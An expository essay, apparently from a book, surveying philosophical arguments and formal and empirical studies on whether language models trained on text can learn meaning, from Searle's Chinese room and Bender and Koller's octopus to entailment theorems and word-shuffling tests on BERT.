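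An image classifier shows why the requirement is still attractive. It outputs "class 949", a label that means nothing in itself. The label is connected to strawberries because people photographed strawberries and others sorted the pictures. A language model trained on text is connected to cakes less directly, through people who baked them, ate them and wrote about it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough contact.

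## Whether words can have meaning for a system trained on text

There are several well-known arguments that words cannot mean anything to a system trained only on text. The most famous is older than language models and applies to every computer program.

### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never mentions eating, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Some researchers claimed that their programs literally understood the stories.

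Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is a lot of squiggles. Two more batches arrive, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that they concern a hamburger. The argument goes as follows:

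1. By following the rules, Searle runs the program, and he doesn't understand Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
3. So running this program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.
4. The example works the same way for any other program, so no program is enough.

Searle argues that this is so because a program only follows rules for handling symbols by their shape, or syntax. Understanding requires semantics, a grasp of what the symbols are about, and he holds that syntax alone never supplies it. He accepts that machines can understand, because he considers the brain a machine, but he attributes the brain's understanding to physical and chemical powers that a program lacks.

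Language models have no hand-written rules about restaurants, but Searle's argument covers them too, since a person could in principle do all their arithmetic on paper. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 100 billion multiplications per token. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need more than 3,000 years to produce the first token. The argument's logic doesn't depend on speed, but few of us have reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand.

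Critics at Berkeley reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the files and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle then supposes that the man memorises everything, leaves the room and does the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. One could reply that a second subsystem inside the man does understand. Searle objects that this subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

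Searle's argument is weakest where he infers that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess program that Alan Turing wrote in the 1940s for a person to carry out by hand. The person needn't know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves, so someone who memorised the instructions could win a game without knowing he had played one. The philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it absurd that their joint activity could understand English. Both cases undermine Searle's inference, because the man could honestly report that he understands no Chinese even if the system understood it, though neither case proves that a memorised program understands Chinese.

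Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle notes that this reply already concedes to him that understanding depends on causal contact with the world as well as on symbols. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still sees only squiggles. Searle's answer again looks for the understanding in the man, so it has the same weakness as his answer about memorising. The robot reply has become topical because many chatbots now accept pictures. A picture reaches the model as lists of numbers, which for Searle would be one more batch of symbols.

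Searle accepts that his argument applies even to a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes, has the man open and close the valves, and finds no understanding in the man or the pipes. For Searle, what a program has learned, and how, therefore makes no difference. By his reasoning, a model trained on text would fail to understand for the same reason as a perfect simulation of a person, and no experiment on either could show otherwise. We need an argument about learning to find out whether text in particular is too poor a source of meaning.

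### A dictionary in an unknown language

Suppose you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition would lead you only to more symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to present what he called the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between words and the things in the world that they are about. Harnad argued that at least some symbols must get this connection from outside the language, for instance through perception. A model trained only on text seems to have the same problem as the person learning from the dictionary.

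However, people often learn a word without encountering the thing it stands for. In 2022 the computational linguist Christopher Manning gave the example of someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. The word then has some meaning for her through its connections to India, reeds and music. Manning concluded that understanding meaning is understanding such networks of connections, and that language models learn meanings in this sense.

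In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt replies that the explanation helps only a reader who already understands "Indian" and "oboe". He distinguishes context, which includes the situation and the world people live in, from co-text, which is only the surrounding text. A baby understands a good deal of context before its first word, such as what the people around it are doing, whereas a language model has only co-text. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, similarly notes in her lecture slides that children don't learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need interaction. Durt grants that co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, since its patterns come from people who used the words in real situations.

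Some facts can't be recovered from relations between words. If every text in the world swapped "left" and "right", most people would be described as left-handed and the British as driving on the right, but the network of connections between words would have exactly the same shape. It would therefore be impossible to work out from the network alone which word refers to which side. A single example from outside the network would be enough to work this out for both words and for everything defined in terms of them.

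In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something close to this by giving GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world written out as text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model then handled direction words that were not among the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but failed when they scrambled the pairing of words and directions. It had evidently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and could use a few examples to fit the whole set to the grid. Similarly, a 2021 study found that the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models partly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception. These results suggest that a model may need far fewer outside connections than the dictionary example implies. But the grid was made of text, so the experiment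 doesn't show that GPT-3 could have connected "left" with a side of a room.

If lack of experience matters, models should differ most from people on what people know through their bodies. Xu and colleagues reported this pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had language models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on features such as how pleasant the thing is, how strongly one experiences it by sight or smell, and how much one acts on it with a hand or foot. The models' ratings matched people's best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least on movement features. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features.

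This is good evidence that text conveys some parts of a concept better than others, but weaker evidence about whether the models understood the words. Someone born without a sense of smell might give "rose" an unusual rating too, and we would hardly say she doesn't know what the word means. The models in the study are also several generations old.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in 2020, with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered bears or anything else on land.

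The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between the forms of a language and something outside the language.
2. A system trained only on text, like the octopus, receives only the forms.
3. Nobody can learn such a relation from one side of it.

It follows that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

The bear makes the conclusion vivid, but it is a poor test of today's models because their training text includes survival guides, hunting stories and park rangers' advice, whereas the cable carried only two people's conversation. A current chatbot can give a sensible answer about a bear. Bender and Koller could reply that the answer is still only form, and that only the frightened islander connects it with an animal. That reply is consistent, but it means their argument never depended on failure with the bear, so a chatbot's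 sensible answer doesn't refute it.

The premise that nobody can learn the relation from one side is open to doubt, because what the islanders write depends on what happens to them. If messages about a leaking roof regularly follow messages about a dark sky, the octopus has some evidence about how events on the island are connected, even though it has never seen a roof. Mathematics can help show how much of the relation such evidence determines.

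Many systems also no longer fit the premise that they receive only form. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that an agent can delete a file and then find that it can no longer open it. This gives the agent feedback from the world on words like "file" and "delete", which the octopus could not get because it could only listen. The book adds that this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and changes its parameters only if developers later train it on records of the agent's actions. Nobody had yet tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words.

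Pavlick has argued that thought experiments can't settle the question. If grounding is supposed to give representations a certain structure, researchers can look for that structure in a trained model. Finding it would count against Bender and Koller only if having the structure is enough for words to have meaning for the model. They could reply that a map of an island also has the right structure, but has no meaning for the paper it is printed on.

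In the 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on what a text-only model could do in principle, which made it a kind of vote on the conclusion of the octopus thought experiment. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, and many current systems also learn from images and from the results of their own actions. It therefore shows how divided the field was on the philosophical question, but it is a poor guide to what researchers think of current systems.

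### Parrots and prediction

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper is mostly about the harms of building ever larger models, but its best-known passage describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. We are used to text written by someone who meant something by it, so we supply the meaning ourselves when we read a model's output.

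Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* makes a similar diagnosis and calls the result "epistemia", a state where an observer can't distinguish simulated knowledge from real knowledge. The warning is sound, because people can speak confidently about things they don't understand, so a fluent answer is weak evidence of understanding. But fluency isn't evidence against understanding either, since many fluent speakers know their subject.

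Bender has since widened her criticism. In an interview about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless comparisons between machines and people can hide the harms machines do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has been a marketing term since 1956 and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She objects that researchers have treated huge datasets and collections of varied tests as proxies for general ability, which led to unsupported claims that systems had achieved "natural language understanding". A month later, in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she listed the "computational metaphor" among the ways AI research and sales dehumanise people.

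The objection to the tests is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the octopus argument, because a system could pass a test by a shortcut even if text could teach meaning. Her article also claims that the technologies sold as AI are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. That is true of a chess engine and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but less true of a language model, since the same model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

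People often shorten the parrot argument to "it only predicts the next word". This ignores later training. It also confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, as Millière and Buckner point out. Natural selection, for example, favoured traits that led to more descendants, and it produced eyes. Eyes help animals reproduce by letting them see, so a description that mentioned only reproduction would explain little about them.

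Schüle gives three examples of the prediction task. A model has to continue "the cat sat on the" with "mat", a question about the capital of France with "Paris", and a request to translate "sea otter" into French with "loutre de mer". The training procedure is the same for all three. But a system that regularly continues translation requests correctly can translate, and calling its output a prediction doesn't make the translation any worse.

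Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that models understand anything. A model trained on thousands of chess games can produce plausible moves without much insight into chess. Some sceptics therefore claim, more cautiously, that models do well on problems close to their training examples but are unreliable on problems further from them. Experiments can test this claim, whereas the statement that a model predicts words is compatible with either result. The philosopher Lisa Titus has argued that sensitivity to statistics explains models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. The two explanations compete only if the statistics don't capture meaning, and they partly capture at least one aspect of it, the similarity between words.

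### Borrowing a word from people who know what it means

Most people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano know him only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic. The axioms were largely Richard Dedekind's work. If "Peano" meant "whoever discovered the axioms", these people would be talking about Dedekind when they used the name. But they are talking about Peano and have a false belief about him.

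Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name refers to something through the chain of speakers that leads back to the original naming, not through what the speaker believes. Hilary Putnam developed a similar view of words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "elm".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extended this account to language models in 2024. The people who wrote the training text used words that already referred to things. If a model belongs to their linguistic community in the relevant sense, its words can inherit the same reference, so that "Peano" in its output refers to Peano and "dog" refers to dogs. Few of us have had any direct contact with Peano, yet we can refer to him, which counts against the assumption behind the grounding problem that each system must make its own connection with the world.

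Kripke's account, however, requires a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give the name to your cat, you start a new chain. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything, so this requirement might exclude it.

Millière and Buckner survey philosophers' replies to this objection. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention. The intention is meant to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and a model built to reproduce patterns of use does that anyway. Jessica Pepp argues that no such intention is required. She points out that people sometimes repeat names involuntarily and that children use names competently, and she concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. Emma Borg holds that a model's words have their ordinary meanings because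 the model defers to the linguistic community, even though it lacks the kind of understanding that conscious agents have.

These answers make inherited reference more plausible because they require less of the speaker, but this also makes it less interesting as a reply to the sceptic. If mechanical repetition is enough, "dog" in a model's output can refer to dogs even if the model understands nothing. Similarly, a person who knows only that Peano was "some mathematician" refers to him despite knowing little about him. The inheritance account therefore gives good reason to reject the claim that models' sentences are meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether they mean anything to the model.

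Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept this consequence. They compare language models to libraries and printing presses, cultural technologies that pass on what people have written. A library book can be about Napoleon without the library thinking about him. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model's output is meaningful, but its meaning derives entirely from the human text it was trained on.

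They also raise a problem for their own view. Suppose you ask a model to draw a castle out of keyboard characters, and it labels one of the two towers "Morvane", then describes Morvane as taller than the other and having two windows. Nobody in the training text named that tower, so the name can't have inherited its reference, which leaves the question of who gave it one.

If we say that the model gave "Morvane" its reference, the model seems to have had the sort of intention that the library comparison was meant to avoid attributing to it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may sometimes have to attribute such intentions to a model, if beliefs and intentions are the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp proposes something more modest, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might achieve by processing its input and its own output. A defender of the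 library could reply that "Morvane" refers to nothing until the user adopts the name. This is less convincing when nobody is reading, for instance when an agent names part of its plan and uses the name to keep track of that part for the next hour.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Another reply to the grounding problem is that words may not need reference to have meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill observed in 2022 that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although we can't point at justice and there are no perpetual motion machines. They argue that such words get their meanings from their relations to other concepts. Anyone who understands "perpetual motion machine", for example, knows that such a machine would run for ever without fuel and that physics rules it out.

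Philosophers call this conceptual role semantics. On this view, a word's meaning depends on the part its concept plays in a person's thinking, especially which conclusions she draws from it and which reasons lead her to it. People use these concepts when they write, so their writing is full of such connections, and a system could learn them from text. The circularity of dictionary definitions then wouldn't prevent the system from learning meaning, because a large enough part of that network of connections would be the meaning.

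The view had problems long before anyone applied it to language models. If a word's meaning depends on its place in the whole network, then changing any part of the network could change every meaning. Someone who learns that chocolate is poisonous to dogs would come to mean something slightly different by "dog", and perhaps by "cake" as well. Two people with different beliefs would never mean quite the same thing. The view also doesn't explain what makes a sentence true. "The bakery is on the left" is true or false because of where the bakery is, and a network of relations between words can't determine this by itself, since the relations could stay the same if "left" and "right" were exchanged.

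Ned Block, who used his table of conversations to argue that good answers aren't enough for intelligence, was also one of the main defenders of conceptual role semantics. His version included the links from perception to concepts and from concepts to action. A model that only reads and writes text has no obvious counterpart to these links, although an agent with a camera and tools has something closer. Block also wondered whether conceptual role is a kind of meaning or only helps to determine it.

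It is also unclear whether models have learned the right kind of relations. A conceptual role consists of inferences, which can be correct or incorrect, but two words can be strongly correlated without either supporting any conclusion about the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two relevant findings. Researchers who trained models on statements of the form "A is B" found that the models often couldn't answer with A when asked about B. For example, a model might name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when given the mother's name. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported what they call Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. Models correctly defined a concept, such as a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, and then made mistakes in applying it that no person who could define it would make.

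The failure to reverse a statement is less serious than it looks. Models easily reverse both facts when they are in the prompt, so the problem is how training stores facts, not a failure to grasp that the relation works both ways. The rhyme scheme is a stronger objection to Piantadosi and Hill's theory. Recognising examples is part of a concept's role, so a model that can define the rhyme scheme but not use it has only part of that role and, on their theory, only part of the meaning.

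### What feedback could add

A frog has nerve cells that fire when a fly passes, and it snaps at the fly. When a bee sets them off, the frog seems to have made a mistake. But if the cells signal whatever makes them fire, they signal "fly or bee", and the frog was right. Many philosophers solve this problem by appealing to function. The cells were useful to the frog's ancestors for catching flies, so their function is to detect flies, and firing at a bee is an error.

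The same problem arises for the internal states of a language model, because pretraining selects whatever helps to predict text. A state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural has an obvious function, but one that concerns only language. Even a state that corresponds to some fact about the world may have been selected only because it helps predict what people write. If many writers wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the mistake.

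Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can supply the missing function. When people compare a model's answers, they prefer accurate ones. A rater who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra will reject "Sydney", however often it appears in the training text. Training then favours internal states that contribute to true answers, and on the theory of function those states acquire the role of tracking the world. They could then misrepresent it, as the frog misrepresents the bee. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs a history of selection for getting the world right in order to represent it, and that a camera and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient.

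Schüle thinks that such feedback mostly controls a model's output, and he notes that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before developers used it. This doesn't quite refute Mollo and Millière, because a thing can gain a function while changing very little. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. But Schüle's observation does mean that feedback can't explain where the abilities came from. If Mollo and Millière are right, two models could give almost the same answers even though only one model's words were about the world. People who think that understanding is an ability will find this hard to accept.

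A more practical difficulty is that raters don't always check the facts. If a rater judges an answer by how plausible it sounds, training favours internal states whose function is to convince the rater. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly avoids this. When the reward depends on whether code passes its tests, for example, a convincing tone doesn't help. By Mollo and Millière's reasoning, such training should give internal states the function of tracking what the code does. However, tests can miss errors, and code is a much narrower subject than everyday things like dogs and bakeries.

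## What mathematics says about learning meaning from text

In a programming version of their octopus story, Bender and Koller argued that a learner that had read all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but had never seen a program run, could not work out what the programs do. But programmers also write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which stops with an error unless x equals 3. Most tests in finished code pass, so they contain clues about what the code means. Ordinary text has similar clues, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which indicates that two descriptions fit one animal. Several researchers have tried to prove how much a learner could get from such clues.

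### Asking which expressions are interchangeable

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) imagined a learner with the best possible access to such clues. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the right answer. It can ask any number of questions, but it must eventually stop and write down a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, then uses two of these representations to decide whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

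A learner that can test whether two expressions are interchangeable can work out which ones have the same meaning in any language where each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call this property strong transparency. In sums of whole numbers, for example, "2+6" is worth 8 both on its own and in "2+6+4". The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1 and 2, and tests whether each is interchangeable with "2+6". The first match is "8", the ninth string, so the learner writes down 9. It also writes down 9 for "5+3", but 8 for "2+5". The search always ends, because the list includes the expression itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, and this holds in every context because values never change.

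With variables, this method fails. "x + 6" is worth 8 after "x = 2" and 9 after "x = 3", so no single number can represent it. A cleverer representation might still work, so Merrill and colleagues constructed a case in which none does. It consists of programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

M is a secret number, possibly infinite, that is the same in every program. Other programs have a different number in place of 5. The learner has to represent "leq()" well enough that the second program can decide, for every such number, whether "leq()" has the same value as "True".

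Suppose M is infinite, so the answer to every question is yes. The learner has to stop somewhere, say after trying numbers up to a million. If M had been 1,000,001, the learner would have received the same answers and written down the same representations. But with two million in place of 5, "leq()" is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,000,001. The learner must therefore fail in at least one case.

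This limit on learning is weaker than it may seem. A learner that knows M can emulate the language even though the value of "leq()" still changes from program to program, so context-dependence alone doesn't prevent learning. The obstacle is that M is hidden and can't be settled by any finite number of questions. A person who could ask only these questions would fail too. If the programs only use numbers up to a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M with 20 questions by halving the range each time. The definition used by Merrill and colleagues also allows no errors, whereas we usually say that people understand a language despite occasional slips. They prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder than code.

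### Training transformers on equations

A proof that some learner can succeed doesn't show that a transformer will. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers do in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, using formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained small transformers on equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). No equation had a bare T or F on either side, so the training text never included a direct statement of a formula's value.

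One model predicted the next token, and another filled in blanks. Wu and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to decide whether two new formulas had the same value. They also had the models complete equations with T or F directly. In a second version of the language, "not T" turned T into F in certain other parts of the formula, so values depended on context. These are the percentages of right answers, where guessing would give 50:

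| | Fixed values | Context-dependent values |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model, probe | 98.8 | 79.9 |
| Next-token model, direct answers | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Fill-in model, probe | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Fill-in model, direct answers | 95.4 | 50.4 |

The models therefore learned to evaluate formulas from text alone. Context-dependence made this harder, as the theory suggests, but the next-token model still did far better than chance on the second language.

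The result also depended on how much the training text showed about how the equals sign works. When the next-token model saw only equations of the form a = b, the probe did no better than guessing. Adding a = a and b = b raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and adding b = a as well raised it to 98.8%. People seldom write sentences like "a cat is a cat", so ordinary text may not help in the same way.

English is not strongly transparent either. Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is one, because she doesn't know they are the same person. If the two names had the same fixed meaning everywhere, and a sentence's meaning depended only on the meanings of its parts, "Lois believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois believes Clark Kent is a hero" would have to mean the same thing.

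Wu and colleagues looked for this distinction in GPT-2 and BERT. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" doesn't change whether "He speaks Lao" is true, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" can change whether "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is true, since she may not know that he went to space. When both clauses appeared in one sentence, so that the verbs alone didn't reveal the answer, probes scored 50.4% on GPT-2 and 51.0% on BERT.

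This is weak evidence that the models missed the distinction, because in the logic experiment the probe also scored about 50% on a fill-in model that gave 95.4% right answers when tested directly. Comparing the sentences' vectors without a probe didn't reveal the distinction either, but the two models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards.

### Getting entailment from probabilities

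Understanding a language also includes recognising entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". People rarely write the second straight after the first, because it adds nothing, but they might well continue with "One is orange". Sentences that rarely follow each other could therefore reveal entailments.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assumed that all text comes from what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying too much. In a simplified form, such a speaker who has just said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

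e^(information that y adds after x − cost of y)

where longer sentences cost more. Ending the text is also an option, and it adds no information. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when

p(x y) / p(x end) = p(y y) / p(y end)

Here p(x y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. The left-hand side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, neither choice adds information, so the ratio depends only on their costs. On the right-hand side, y is repeated, so the second y also adds no information. The costs are the same, so the two ratios are equal.

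For example, let x be "I have a cat" and y be "I have a pet", and suppose an ideal model gives these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

- After "I have a cat", the text ends with probability 0.1 and continues with "I have a pet" with probability 0.0001. The ratio is 0.001.
- After "I have a pet", the text ends with probability 0.05 and repeats the sentence with probability 0.00005. The ratio is again 0.001.

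The ratios match, so having a cat entails having a pet. In the reverse direction, "I have a cat" adds information after "I have a pet", so it might follow with probability 0.02. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.4. If "I have a cat" follows itself with probability 0.0001, dividing by 0.1 gives 0.001. The ratios differ by a factor of 400, so having a pet doesn't entail having a cat. The natural logarithm of the factor between the ratios serves as a score, which is 0 in the first direction and about 6 in the second.

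An erratum to the paper adds an exception. The score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x. In that case, y is rarely true but very informative when it is, and the two effects can cancel out.

Real models only estimate these probabilities. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10^10 training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. A model has to generalise instead, and they doubted that standard training would make it accurate enough. The formula needs the probability that a sentence repeats itself, which happens so rarely that a model can estimate it badly with almost no penalty. But in a toy language with seven utterances, even a model that looked at runs of three utterances could separate entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance.

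### Real text reverses the test

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then applied the test to real language models with up to 70 billion parameters, using four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly. Entailed pairs should have scored near zero, lower than pairs with new information, but they tended to score higher.

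The reversed test generally worked better in models that were better at predicting text. It also worked on most of the simpler sentences the researchers wrote to isolate one kind of entailment at a time, such as "Olivia saw Mia", which entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". These pairs are useful because both continuations repeat words from the first sentence. In the larger collections, a model might favour an entailed sentence only because it shares more words with the one before. But the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but hardly anyone would say the second after the first.

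The reversal probably occurs because people repeat themselves much more than Gricean speakers do. Merrill and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers for sentences entailed by the five before them. By a conservative estimate, Gricean speakers would produce at most one such sentence in about 22,000. The actual rate was at least one in 420 on Wikipedia and one in 53 in a collection of news stories. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, often for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained about the lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer spent several sentences on what was wrong with the oysters and then called them disappointing.

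Merrill and colleagues prefer the explanation that some sentences make later ones easier to take in, as a detailed complaint about oysters prepares the reader for the verdict. This could raise the score of entailed pairs enough to reverse the test. Another explanation is that people may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times before applying the test should have restored the original direction, because a listener would hardly miss it five times, but it didn't.

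Merrill and colleagues' account also predicts that an irrelevant sentence between the two related sentences will weaken the effect. "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France" should score lower than the same text without the sentence about James. This was true in the largest models but not consistently in smaller ones, and Merrill and colleagues call the evidence weak. Their account needs an independent way to measure how much one sentence prepares the reader for another, because without one it could explain either a higher or a lower score.

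The reversal leaves the case for learning meaning from text partly intact. Probabilities contain information about entailment, and those from better predictors usually contain more. The 2022 theorem offered a way to identify entailments without labelled examples, but the researchers needed labels to find out which way to read the score, and the direction varies with the type of sentence.

### When a sentence doesn't settle what the speaker meant

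Some information about meaning may not be in the text. For example, Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so someone can ask a friend whether she has chewing gum without saying "you". The friend knows from the situation whom the question is about, but a reader who sees only the sentence may not.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much this matters. Let H be the uncertainty, in bits, about what the speaker means once we know the utterance. Part of it would remain even if we knew the situation, and the rest is what the situation would clear up. If there are K possible meanings, the best achievable probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

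p ≤ 1 − (H − h(p)) / log₂(K − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. If the utterance leaves eight equally likely meanings, H is 3 bits and the formula gives a limit of 1/8, as one would expect. The limit applies to any system, however much text it has learned from.

The calculated limit on accuracy was about 93% for about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left out the pronoun. A crude rule that used the pronoun when there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better than the rule.

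The theorem is sound, but the paper's title overstates it. "Context" here includes the earlier conversation, so the limit applies to interpreting a single line in isolation. A chatbot usually sees the conversation, and a Mandarin speaker shown only one subtitle would face the same limit. A learner that can't resolve one dropped pronoun might still work out from many conversations what dropped pronouns can mean.

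More optimistic theorems assume that the text contains the necessary information. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) supposes that hidden concepts generate text, and that the words so far almost completely determine them. If the possible next tokens are also varied enough, a model that learns to predict them ends up with vectors that are weighted sums of the logarithms of each concept's probability, plus a constant. A simple calculation on the vectors could then recover the concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reaches a similar result for a model's last layer, but acknowledges that one of its main assumptions is hard to check in practice. These theorems don't conflict with Cheng and Cotterell's, because their assumptions exclude the uncertainty that produces the limit.

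### Ideal and real learners

Even the ideal learners in these proofs learn only how expressions relate to one another, so they would still need something outside the text to tell which side "left" refers to. The positive theorems therefore don't refute the claim that reference requires grounding, though they do count against the stronger claim that a system trained on text can't reproduce the relations between meanings.

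The imaginary learner of 2021 had an advantage over a real language model, which can't query its training text and is trained on some false statements. This gap has narrowed for models that write software. A coding agent can write and run a test to check whether two expressions have the same value, much as the learner did. Like a human programmer, it can still miss a case that it doesn't test.

The assumption about speakers is harder to fix, since people repeat, summarise, joke and lie. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general theorem, which assumes only that differences in meaning make some difference to what people write. If so, ideal probabilities contain enough information to recover the entailments. But the proof provides no method for recovering them, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

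The test is even harder to apply to chatbots, because training after pretraining moves their probabilities away from what people would write next. A theorem about how people write therefore applies less directly to those probabilities, even if a chatbot can correctly answer whether one sentence entails another.

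## Scrambled sentences and human readers: tests of sensitivity to word order

Entailment is a demanding test of whether a system has learned meaning. A simpler test is to change the order of the words in a sentence and see whether the system's answer changes as it should. A bag-of-words model fails this test because it ignores word order. Transformers receive information about word order, but a trained model might make little use of it.

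### Shuffling the words of a test

BERT reads a whole sentence at once and was trained to fill in blanks in text. Around 2020, researchers usually adapted it to a task by adding a small output layer and training the network further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Systems built this way had already scored above the human baseline on GLUE, a popular collection of nine language tests.

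Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, checked how much these scores depended on word order. They took examples that a fine-tuned model had answered correctly, shuffled the words of one sentence in each, and counted how many answers stayed the same. In a milder version they only swapped two nouns. They used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, so guessing would give 50%. These are the percentages of answers that stayed the same, averaged over BERT and two close relatives:

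| | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does this passage entail this sentence? | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is this film review positive? | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does this passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 94.3 |

The models correctly called nearly all the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, so the low figure in the top row is a sign that they noticed the change. On the other five tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same. The 75% was for the entailment models, and it is less striking than it sounds because they lost about half of their lead over guessing.

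A model's answer can stay the same when a sentence is scrambled because the task doesn't require word order, because the original order can be inferred from the words, or because the model ignored an order that mattered. Labelling film reviews mostly doesn't require word order, and Pham and colleagues found that a single prominent word predicted the right label at least 60% of the time.

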